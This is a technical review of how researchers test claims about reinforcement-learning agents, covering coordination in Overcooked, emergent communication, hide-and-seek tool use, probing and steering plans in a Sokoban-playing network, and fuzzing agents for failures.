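They trained agents with PPO, using five random seeds for each training method. No learned agent scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, they also tested a hand-designed planner, which lists the jobs that need doing and picks one. It did much better, so the learned agents did not fail because the tests were impossible. The simulated humans that served as training partners also took the tests:

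| Agent | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, set to play as well as possible | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Planner, fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Network that imitates human players | 21% | 45% | 29% |

The planner scored 75% on the memory tests, which is surprising because it has no memory apart from a rule that it moves at random after being stuck for a while. A chef who always does the most urgent job will take over from an absent partner without noticing that the partner is gone. Passing these tests therefore shows that an agent can cope with such a partner, but not that it remembers what the partner did.

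Knott and colleagues then compared ways of training more robust agents. Starting each practice game from a situation taken from games between two people raised the test scores in almost every comparison. But the average reward with a separate set of simulated partners fell for agents trained with planners and stayed about the same for those trained with imitators, so reward alone would not have shown the benefit. Training with 20 imitators instead of one improved both the test scores and the reward, while training with 20 planners did not help and sometimes did harm. The researchers suspect that the planners differed too much from one another for the agent to learn to work with all of them.

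### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

When an agent fails with a new partner, the two may have incompatible conventions, such as different ideas about who fetches the dishes. Or the partner's movements may have put the agent in a situation it never saw in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten PPO agents, each only with a copy of itself, and then paired them with one another. They trained another ten in the same way, except that practice games started from situations collected from games between different members of the group. These agents never trained with one another either, so they could not develop shared conventions.

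| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with own copy | Ordinary training: with other agents | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two other kitchens, agents did about equally well with any partner from the start. Gessler and colleagues concluded that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations. Forced Coordination strongly supports this, since the gap there shrank from 61 points to 8. But gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in the remaining two kitchens, so conventions may still matter there. The test was also somewhat easy, because the starting situations came from games among the same ten agents that later served as partners. Using a partner from outside that group would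 have been fairer.

They also designed kitchens in which only one chef can see which recipe to cook. In one of these, ordinary agents averaged 145 points with copies of themselves and −81 with other agents. Varied starts changed these scores only to 161 and −55. Recordings showed that conventions did clash in this case, because the agents had developed private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that other agents did not understand.

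Agents trained together can rely on conventions instead of observations. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a game in which four agents earn rewards for predicting one another's actions. Agents that could see their neighbours' previous moves scored 9.6 to 10.0. "Blind" agents, which received no observations, scored 8.9 to 9.2 by settling on predictable actions. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules, every type of agent scored between 4.0 and 4.8.

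The agents that could see were able to learn to use what they saw, but they had not done so because the original game gave them no reason to. When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents with fixed-rule partners from the start, agents with memory learned to predict those partners, while blind agents did not.

### Sharing a kitchen without helping

Two chefs can also earn a good score by working separately. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents rely on each other by counting the times one chef's action made the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call such a handover constructive if the object contributes to the goal and does not just go back and forth.

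In one test, agents from four published training methods played Counter Circuit, where passing onions across the counter is efficient but optional. Each agent played with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for it to use. Agents trained with two of the methods, HSP and FCP, ignored every onion and scored nothing. An agent trained with a third method, COLE, ignored 89% of them and made 0.6 constructive handovers per game, compared with 4.4 when both chefs followed the script.

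Two agents with the same score differed in how much they cooperated. The COLE and HSP agents each earned 120 points when playing with copies of themselves in the same kitchen, but COLE made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP only 1.8.

In a study with 36 people, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of the objects that people offered them in Counter Circuit and 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination, where neither chef can make soup alone. Reward was closely correlated with constructive handovers in Forced Coordination (0.81) but not in Counter Circuit (0.19). The correlation in Forced Coordination largely follows from the recipe and its scoring, because each soup earns 20 points and needs four handovers, three for onions and one for a dish. Teams of a person and a COLE agent averaged 56.87 points and 11.37 handovers, which is almost exactly that ratio.

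Agents that ignore an onion can still be cooperating in a sense, as when two chefs make separate soups and keep out of each other's way, but this measure doesn't count that. This is a weak explanation for the games with the scripted partner, because working alone earned these agents few points or none. The claim that they cooperate therefore holds where the kitchen forces them to, but much less where they have a choice.

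Average scores are still the usual evidence. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports them for the five original kitchens and also checks whether an agent can predict its partner's next action. The check is useful, but an agent that predicts correctly may still not act on the prediction.

### Do agents listen to each other's messages?

Researchers often give agents a channel for sending symbols with no built-in meaning, then look for signs that a language has emerged. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. It found that most existing measures detected only signalling. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep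 Learning Era* (2020), a survey, likewise notes that a receiver can ignore even very informative messages.

One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Mutual information is a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). The tester takes one game, substitutes each message the sender could have sent, and records how the receiver's action probabilities change:

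$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{\text{games}} \sum_{m} \sum_{a} p(a, m) \log \frac{p(a, m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}, \qquad p(a,m) = \pi_1(a \mid o_1, m)\,\pi_2(m \mid o_2)$$

Here $T$ is the number of games, $\pi_2$ is the sender's policy, $\pi_1$ is the receiver's, and $o_2$ and $o_1$ are what they observe. Suppose there are two equally likely messages, and the receiver moves left 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. The CIC is then about 0.37. If the receiver moves left half the time after either message, the CIC is 0. The calculation treats each game separately because the right action after a given message may differ between games, and averaging over games first could cancel out the message's effects.

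Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game in which both see a table of payoffs that changes every round, exchange messages, and then act at the same time. Speaker consistency measures how closely an agent's messages are related to its next action. In the smallest version of the game, with two actions and four possible messages, it was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages. One agent clearly signalled its next action, so the pair appeared to be communicating.

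The researchers then trained new agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived. These messages could not possibly help the receiver, but speaker consistency was about the same:

| Training | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | Speaker consistency, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before arrival | 0.198 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.686 |
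| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The last two rows suggest why. The agents used the same network layers to choose messages and actions. Those layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions, so even an untrained message output will tend to give different messages in those situations. When separate networks chose messages and actions, the relationship almost disappeared.

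The CIC values confirmed that the agents were barely listening. The CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. (The published minimum for the smallest games is 1.386, although the formula implies 0. Since 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, the number of messages, the published values seem to include a constant.) The agents also had little reason to listen, because the payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action almost as accurately.

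These agents' messages carried information, but the agents did not use them to communicate. The scrambling experiment rules out the possibility that the signals emerged because they were useful. Lowe and colleagues do not say that informative but unused messages occur often, but they expect that such messages could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design.

A tester might instead cut off the messages after training and see whether the score falls. Lowe and colleagues advise against this because the agent may fail only because input without messages is unfamiliar. They prefer to train agents from scratch with and without the channel. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) replaces messages with a "silence" symbol after training, but adds a control in which agents from different pairs play together. The messages in this control look normal,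 so if they don't help the receiver, the problem is more likely to be their content.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) swaps messages while keeping the receiver's situation fixed and requires several other checks before accepting a causal claim. According to the paper, even a clear effect does not prove that a symbol has a meaning people could interpret.

Researchers are now applying such tests to language models that exchange internal activations instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the measures of signalling, listening and CIC to these models. In an experiment from *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent knows which of ten slots to look up, and another has the table of codes but does not know which slot to read. The testers change a code in the table without changing the first agent's input, then check whether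 the first agent's final answer changes to the new code. This test is more demanding than scrambling because the testers predict which wrong answer the agent should give.

### Do hide-and-seek agents use tools?

In 2019, OpenAI reported that agents had learned to use tools by playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, rewarded the hiders when all of them were out of sight and the seekers when they could see at least one hider. Agents earned nothing for touching objects. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The researchers identified six stages:

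1. Hiders run away and seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders push boxes together and lock them in place to build shelters.
3. About 75 million episodes later, seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. After 10 million more, hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent move a box while standing on it.
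6. Hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

The evidence comes from recordings of three training runs and from measurements such as how far boxes moved and how many were locked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the distance a box moved does not show where it went. However, the walls and the objects' positions changed from game to game, so a memorised sequence of moves could not have produced these results. The agents also played with more hiders, ramps and boxes than they had seen in training, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. This is good evidence that the agents move and lock objects in ways that help them win.

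The full set of stages depends on varied training. When the researchers removed the walls and kept the team sizes, boxes and starting positions the same, only two stages appeared.

The evidence for teamwork is weaker. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider, which Baker and colleagues interpret as division of labour. But more hiders would probably lock more boxes even if each one ignored the others. A better test would be to move one hider towards a box and check whether its teammate chooses a different one.

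Baker and colleagues also wanted to know whether hide-and-seek had taught skills that agents could use elsewhere. They took trained agents, reset the last layer of their networks, and trained them further on four new tasks. For a fifth task, counting, they left the agent's network unchanged and trained only a small add-on to read out the answer. They compared the results with networks that had random initial weights and with agents previously rewarded for exploring unfamiliar states:

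| Task | What the agent must do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Predict how many boxes went left or right after they disappear behind walls | Slightly worse than exploration agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
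| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is striking because the hiders were known for building shelters. Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones, so experience with tools is unlikely to explain the small advantage in Construction from Blueprint. On Lock and Return, performance improved with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. This suggests that continued play improved navigation and memory more than general skill with objects.

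The agents may have been using tools in hide-and-seek even though their skills transferred poorly to new tasks. Those tasks had different rewards and, apart from counting, required further training, so they measured how easily a network could adapt a skill. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were hard to reuse because they were entangled with the rest of what the network had learned.

The researchers also trained agents on variations of the game. When hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while hidden, they built their shelters around it. When food could appear anywhere in a larger area, they ignored it and built a small shelter for themselves. In another game, hiders had to protect food from seekers. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and boxed them in, instead of building a large fort around the food as the researchers had expected. These results show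 that training with different rewards can produce different uses of boxes, but not how flexibly any one trained agent uses them.

A tester could check directly, within the original game, whether a seeker uses a ramp as a means of getting into a shelter. The tester could put the seeker near a ramp and a closed shelter, then repeat the game with a gap in the shelter's wall. If the seeker uses the ramp to get in, it should fetch the ramp when the shelter is closed and walk through the gap when there is one. If it has only learned to push ramps towards shelters, it should fetch the ramp in both cases.

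## Do agents trained without a planner learn to plan?

A seeker that fetches a ramp only when the shelter is closed chooses an action for what it makes possible later. Some game-playing programs do this by design. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, has a search procedure that compares moves by simulating what would follow. "Model-free" agents, which include all the PPO and DQN agents described so far, have neither a search procedure nor a separate model of the game to simulate with. Researchers have looked for planning in such agents mostly in the puzzle game Sokoban, where tests have supported the strong claim that these agents can learn to plan.

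### Moves that nobody can undo

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point at once, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The right first move therefore depends on a box and target several squares away that will only matter many moves later.

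Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on up to 900,000 computer-generated levels and tested them on others, so memorised solutions would not have helped. Their best-known network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of three layers stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The usual version makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers before each move, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

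After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99% of the test levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, an earlier agent with a built-in ability to simulate the future, solved 84%.

### More time before the first move

Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist" approach, judging planning by what an agent does rather than how it works. They looked for three signs: coping with new situations, learning from limited data, and playing better with more time to compute. The DRC agent showed all three. Trained on only 10,000 levels, it had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

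To test whether extra computing time helps, researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network kept computing. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. They also examined the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps. Without the delay, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which suggests that it was making hasty moves it could not undo.

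We would expect all this from an agent that plans, but other processes also benefit from extra time. Information in a DRC spreads largely from each square to its neighbours, so a network that only recognises good and bad arrangements of boxes might need several ticks to combine information from opposite sides of the board.

Guez and colleagues responded to this sort of doubt by asking whether, if a network imitates a planner almost perfectly, we should refuse to call it "planning" because of how the network works inside. Their position is reasonable if all that matters is how well the agent plays. But behaviour alone does not show whether the network holds a plan that somebody could read or change before the agent carries it out.

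### Reading a plan from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

They checked these conditions with something close to white-box testing, in which the tester can see inside the program. A black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs. A programmer with a debugger can pause a program, read a variable, overwrite it and let the program continue. Nobody has named the variables in a neural network, so the tester has to find them first.

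Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban plan would take the form of a map, with two facts recorded for each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later and, if so, from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers then trained probes to predict these values. A probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. Here the input $g$ was the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and the probe computed a score for each value $k$:

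$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

The prediction is the value with the highest score. Because a probe this simple can do little computation of its own, good predictions suggest that the information is already there in the network. As a control, the researchers trained probes on the visible contents of the board. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since most squares have the value "never". Averaging the published scores over the five values, for the best layer, gives:

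| Probe's input | Box pushes: network's memory | Box pushes: visible board | Agent's steps: network's memory | Agent's steps: visible board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Three-by-three patch | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The control that uses one square is easy to beat, because a single square reveals almost nothing about the future. The control that uses a patch of squares is a fairer comparison, and the probes of the network's memory still beat it by a wide margin. Giving those probes the neighbouring squares as well improves them only slightly, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the matching square.

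Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the agent stores a list of future actions numbered by time step, such as "left in three steps' time". The probes did only slightly better than the control, even though they received a whole layer's memory as input. This result is evidence against such a list.

### Watching the plan change

The researchers applied the probes at every tick and drew the plan as arrows on the board to watch it develop. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met. Sometimes a short but impossible route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. Sometimes two boxes had routes to the same target, and then one switched to another. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows went round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five published examples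 and kept the old route in the other two.

These pictures are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are suggestive, but they come from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, and people judged them by eye.

When the agent had to stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, its plan predicted its later moves more accurately over the 15 extra ticks. The researchers also built levels like the corridor example above. Longer corridors should require more time if the plan has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first move, and they did. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any delay, but it needed two extra steps to solve that many with ten-square corridors and three with fourteen-square ones.

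### Planting a worse plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, just as an agent's messages can carry information that its partner ignores. So the decisive test is to change the plan the probe finds in the network and see whether the agent follows the new one.

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting the boards gave 200 levels of each kind. Left alone, the agent took the shorter way. The intervention used the probe's own weights, adding $w_k$ to the network's memory at a chosen square:

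$$g' = g + w_k$$

At every step they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short way. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way, until the agent got there or pushed the box off. A trial counted as a success only if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. In the control, they added random vectors of similar size. These are the average success rates for five sets of probes:

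| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked nearly a third of the time in most conditions, and their success varied widely between sets. Merely disturbing the network around the short route can evidently send the agent elsewhere. But the probe vectors did much better, so disturbance accounts for only part of the effect.

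When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and added only those marking the start of the long route, success fell, and it fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's. The high success rates for the agent's path therefore depended heavily on closing off the short route.

Another experiment is more convincing because it made the agent play better. Damage to a network could easily make an agent take a detour, but is unlikely to make it avoid a trap. Bush and colleagues built 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. Adding a single arrow, such as one for stepping into the corridor, let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, although the effect depended on the layer.

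Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of the test on the difficult levels of a standard collection, using about 24,000 situations. They tried to change a single move, and adjusted the size of the change to the situation. If $h$ is the network's activity and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired direction, the new activity is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

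The intervention raises the probe's score to the chosen level $\alpha$ and leaves the activity alone if the score is already that high. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when a case counted as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without immediately trapping the box. Changing the agent's own planned steps succeeded in only 7% and 21% of cases by the same two measures.

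These results seem to conflict with those of Bush and colleagues, whose interventions worked better on the agent's path than on the boxes. But the tests differed, because Bush and colleagues repeatedly changed several squares in levels with two clear routes. In ordinary levels, the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, so its separate plan for its own steps may have little influence.

### Walking in circles

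The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step incurred a small penalty. They recorded 13,702 such circles in medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. They argued that circling gives the network time to compute before the agent makes a move it can't reverse.

If the agent circles to gain time to compute, and not out of pointless habit, it should circle less when it has already had that time. Making it stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. Standing still should also work as well as walking in circles. When the researchers replaced each circle with an equal number of idle steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty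 than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more these agents stood still instead of circling, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

The plan also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points of F1 per step against 0.60 at comparable moments. This is weaker evidence, because plans were worse at the start of a circle (51% against 68%) and so had more room to improve.

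The agent could circle without knowing that it needs more time. Training could have strengthened a tendency to circle whenever the plan is incomplete, because agents that circled failed fewer levels.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to examine the same network's weights. They found that much of the plan could be read without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and 59 of them track future movements. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The weights between these channels build a route roughly as follows:

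1. Weights that respond to the picture mark the first squares of possible routes, next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Carrying straight on is easier than turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
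4. If two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested parts of this account by disrupting the mechanisms it describes. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent normally settled on one within a couple of steps. After they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, which cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, they repeated the test with a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

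Knowing the mechanism also made a repair possible. In 2024 the team had adapted the network to larger boards and tried it on simple but long zigzag levels. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much extra time it had. In 2025 they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, though this was a demonstration on only one level.

### Does this count as planning?

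There is strong evidence that the network holds a plan and that the plan affects what the agent does. It is more debatable whether the network evaluates plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and concluded with "low confidence" that the network does not search in this way.

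The 2025 paper found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the numbers in the path channels do not reflect a route's length, even though each step reduces the agent's reward. The mechanism usually chooses short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They still call the agent a "mesa-optimizer", a term for a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

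The network spreads activity across a grid until two ends meet. Some standard path-finding algorithms work in much the same way and also find short routes by reaching them first, so this mechanism is only weak evidence against planning. However, the network has mainly been shown to reject routes that are blocked or clash with one another. This satisfies the definition of planning used by Bush and colleagues, but not one that requires an agent to compare the expected rewards of complete plans.

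It is also unclear how far the finding extends to other networks and games. Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well, since each move affects only nearby squares and every route has an obvious start and end. The DRC suits Sokoban too, because its memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in two DRC networks of other shapes and in a network with no memory between moves, and the 2025 study found the same main components in four more DRC networks. Beyond Sokoban, Bush and colleagues have only preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three studies of the network's internals, so the research groups are not fully independent.

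In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans. The teams had no access to the web or to the paper by Bush and colleagues, but they recovered an average of 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They did best on what probes can detect and less well on interventions, and they did not discover that the plan grows from both ends. The original paper may have been in the training data of the language models the teams used, but other systems using the same or similar models recovered at most 19% of the findings, so memory alone probably does not explain the result. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers.

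*Looped Actor* (2026) studies related policy networks that repeat a computation before acting, in six environments including Sokoban and robot arm control.

Bush and colleagues also outlined how to apply their method to Breakout. A tester would probe for the bricks the agent will hit over the next ten returns, check whether they form a tunnel from the bottom of the wall to the top, and then alter that plan to make the agent dig somewhere else. They did not run this experiment, but it would test the claim about tunnelling more directly than any test on Atari agents so far.

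## How are failures found automatically?

In every test described so far, a person designed the situations to check somebody's claim about an agent. Foley and colleagues hollowed out columns of bricks because others had written about tunnels, and Bush and colleagues built corridors because they suspected planning. People are unlikely to think of every situation in which an agent fails, so testers also use programs that generate thousands of situations and save the ones where the agent fails. The program must recognise failures without human help, so it usually looks for obvious ones, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting something. Fuzzing researchers call these failures "crashes", although the agent's software keeps running.

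### Fuzzing an agent step by step

The simplest automatic method is random testing, which runs the agent from randomly chosen starting states. This is slow if the agent is good. When one start in 1,000 leads to a failure, finding a failure takes 1,000 episodes on average. Fuzzing uses the results of earlier episodes to choose later ones. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, developed a fuzzer that alters only the starting state, such as the positions and angles of 100 vehicles in a driving simulator:

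1. Fill a pool with random starting inputs. Run the agent from each and record the total reward and the sequence of states.
2. Estimate how sensitive the agent is to each input. Change the input slightly, run the agent again, and divide the change in reward by the size of the change in the input.
3. Pick an input from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Alter it with a little random noise and check that the result is a legal starting state.
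5. Run the agent from the altered input for a fixed number of steps.
6. If the agent crashes, save the input as a finding. If not, add it to the pool when the agent earned less reward than from the original input, or when the sequence of states was new. Otherwise discard it.
7. Go back to step 3 until time runs out.

Step 6 lets small changes accumulate. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 100 from one start and 80 from an altered version. The fuzzer keeps the altered version and may later change it into one where the agent earns 55. After a few more changes, the agent may crash. Random testing would have to generate that last start directly.

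The fuzzer changes only the start of an episode, because changing a frame in the middle could produce a sequence that would never occur. Its oracle also ignores odd decisions that do no harm. To see how much a single bad decision matters, Pang and colleagues forced a driving agent to steer hard left or right in randomly chosen frames. When they changed 1% of its decisions, it had no collisions in 1,000 ten-second runs. When they changed half, it collided in only 11.5% of runs. A differential or metamorphic test that counts every inconsistent action as a fault would therefore report many faults that matter little.

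### How MDPFuzz measures novelty

A fuzzer guided only by reward could spend all its time on one weakness. Fuzzers for ordinary programs reduce this risk by keeping inputs that reach new lines of code. An agent's network has no comparable lines, so MDPFuzz looks for new sequences of states instead.

Comparing each sequence with every earlier one would take too long, about 54 seconds once there are 1,000 of them. MDPFuzz instead estimates a probability density, which is high for sequences that resemble earlier ones and low for unfamiliar ones. By the Markov property, the next state depends on the past only through the current state, so the density of a whole sequence breaks up into short pieces:

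$$p(s_0, \dots, s_M) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-1} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

The fuzzer needs only two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. It estimates each with a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped curves:

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k \, \mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the weight of curve $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its spread. If a sequence's density is below a threshold $\tau$, the fuzzer treats the sequence as new and adjusts the curves to include it. In one example, $\tau$ is 0.01 and a sequence has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer adds its starting input to the pool. The adjustment raises the density there to 0.048, so similar sequences no longer count as new. Each check takes about a quarter of a second, regardless of how many sequences came before.

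Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five models, three of them trained by reinforcement learning, and found an average of 81 to 162 crashes per model. In one crash, a stationary car accelerated without steering and hit a fence five seconds later. They reported that the fuzzer found far more crashes with the novelty measure than without it.

### Does the novelty measure help?

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) checked that result with the original code and found serious bugs in the code. In a game where agents cooperate to reach landmarks, the pool stored the final states of episodes instead of the starting states. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, about 20% of the supposedly altered inputs were unchanged. Only BipedalWalker had a version without novelty to compare with, and the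 comparison was unfair because that version still spent time calculating densities that it then ignored.

Researchers who repaired the code and added the missing versions found that the fuzzer without novelty did better on three of the four tasks. The exception was driving in CARLA, a realistic traffic simulator. In the landmark game, the version with novelty did better only when they left a bug in the code, which suggests that the bug was present in the original experiments.

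They then wrote their own program from the published description and tested it on seven tasks. They gave each method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed number of hours, so that slow calculations would not put novelty at a disadvantage. The fuzzer without novelty still found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. They also tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other settings, but found none that would justify the novelty measure.

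One likely reason is that most of the densities were either close to zero or enormous, so they hardly distinguished between degrees of novelty. The formula multiplies ratios together. If each of 100 ratios is 0.9, their product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is nearly 14,000.

In their replication, Mazouni and colleagues found that the Gaussian mixture strategy was slow and that fuzzing was effective mostly without it, and they explicitly recommend against using it. Kang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that simpler fuzzing often works better. That is more accurate than the summary in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), which says the replication found the strategy effective but slow.

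The replication tested only one way of measuring novelty, so others may still help. It also supports fuzzing in general, since both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. The exception was Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game in which the agent failed from about 0.5% of starts. The failing starts were clustered, which should have favoured the fuzzers, but all three methods did about equally well.

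### Other ways to search

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) searched the game Super Mario Bros. for "boundary states", where one wrong action leads to certain death but another can still save Mario. Their program tries one action after another until Mario finishes the level or dies. When he dies, the program backs up to an earlier state and tries something else. The states it has to back up to are the boundary states.

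Since an action may not always have the same result, the program repeats it. If the rarest outcome has probability $p$, the number of repeats needed to see that outcome with probability $c$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(1 - c)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, this gives 22 repeats.

To test an agent, the program replays the actions that lead to a boundary state and then lets the agent play for 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of these tests. Another, trained for the same number of episodes but with more actions to choose from, failed about 38%. Across all the agents, higher rewards usually went with fewer failures (a correlation of −0.7). But among the agents with little training, the one that failed least often also earned the lowest reward. Because the agent did not choose the actions that led to the boundary state, these tests measure how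 well it gets out of trouble rather than how often it gets into it.

Running the agent often takes more computation than any other part of a search, so some methods predict which runs will fail. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduces Indago, which uses the many failures an agent has during training. Indago trains a classifier on the training runs to predict from an environment's settings whether the agent will fail. It then searches for new settings that the classifier rates as risky and runs the trained agent only in the riskiest ones. On parking, walking and driving tasks, Indago found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many random settings and used a predictor to choose among them.

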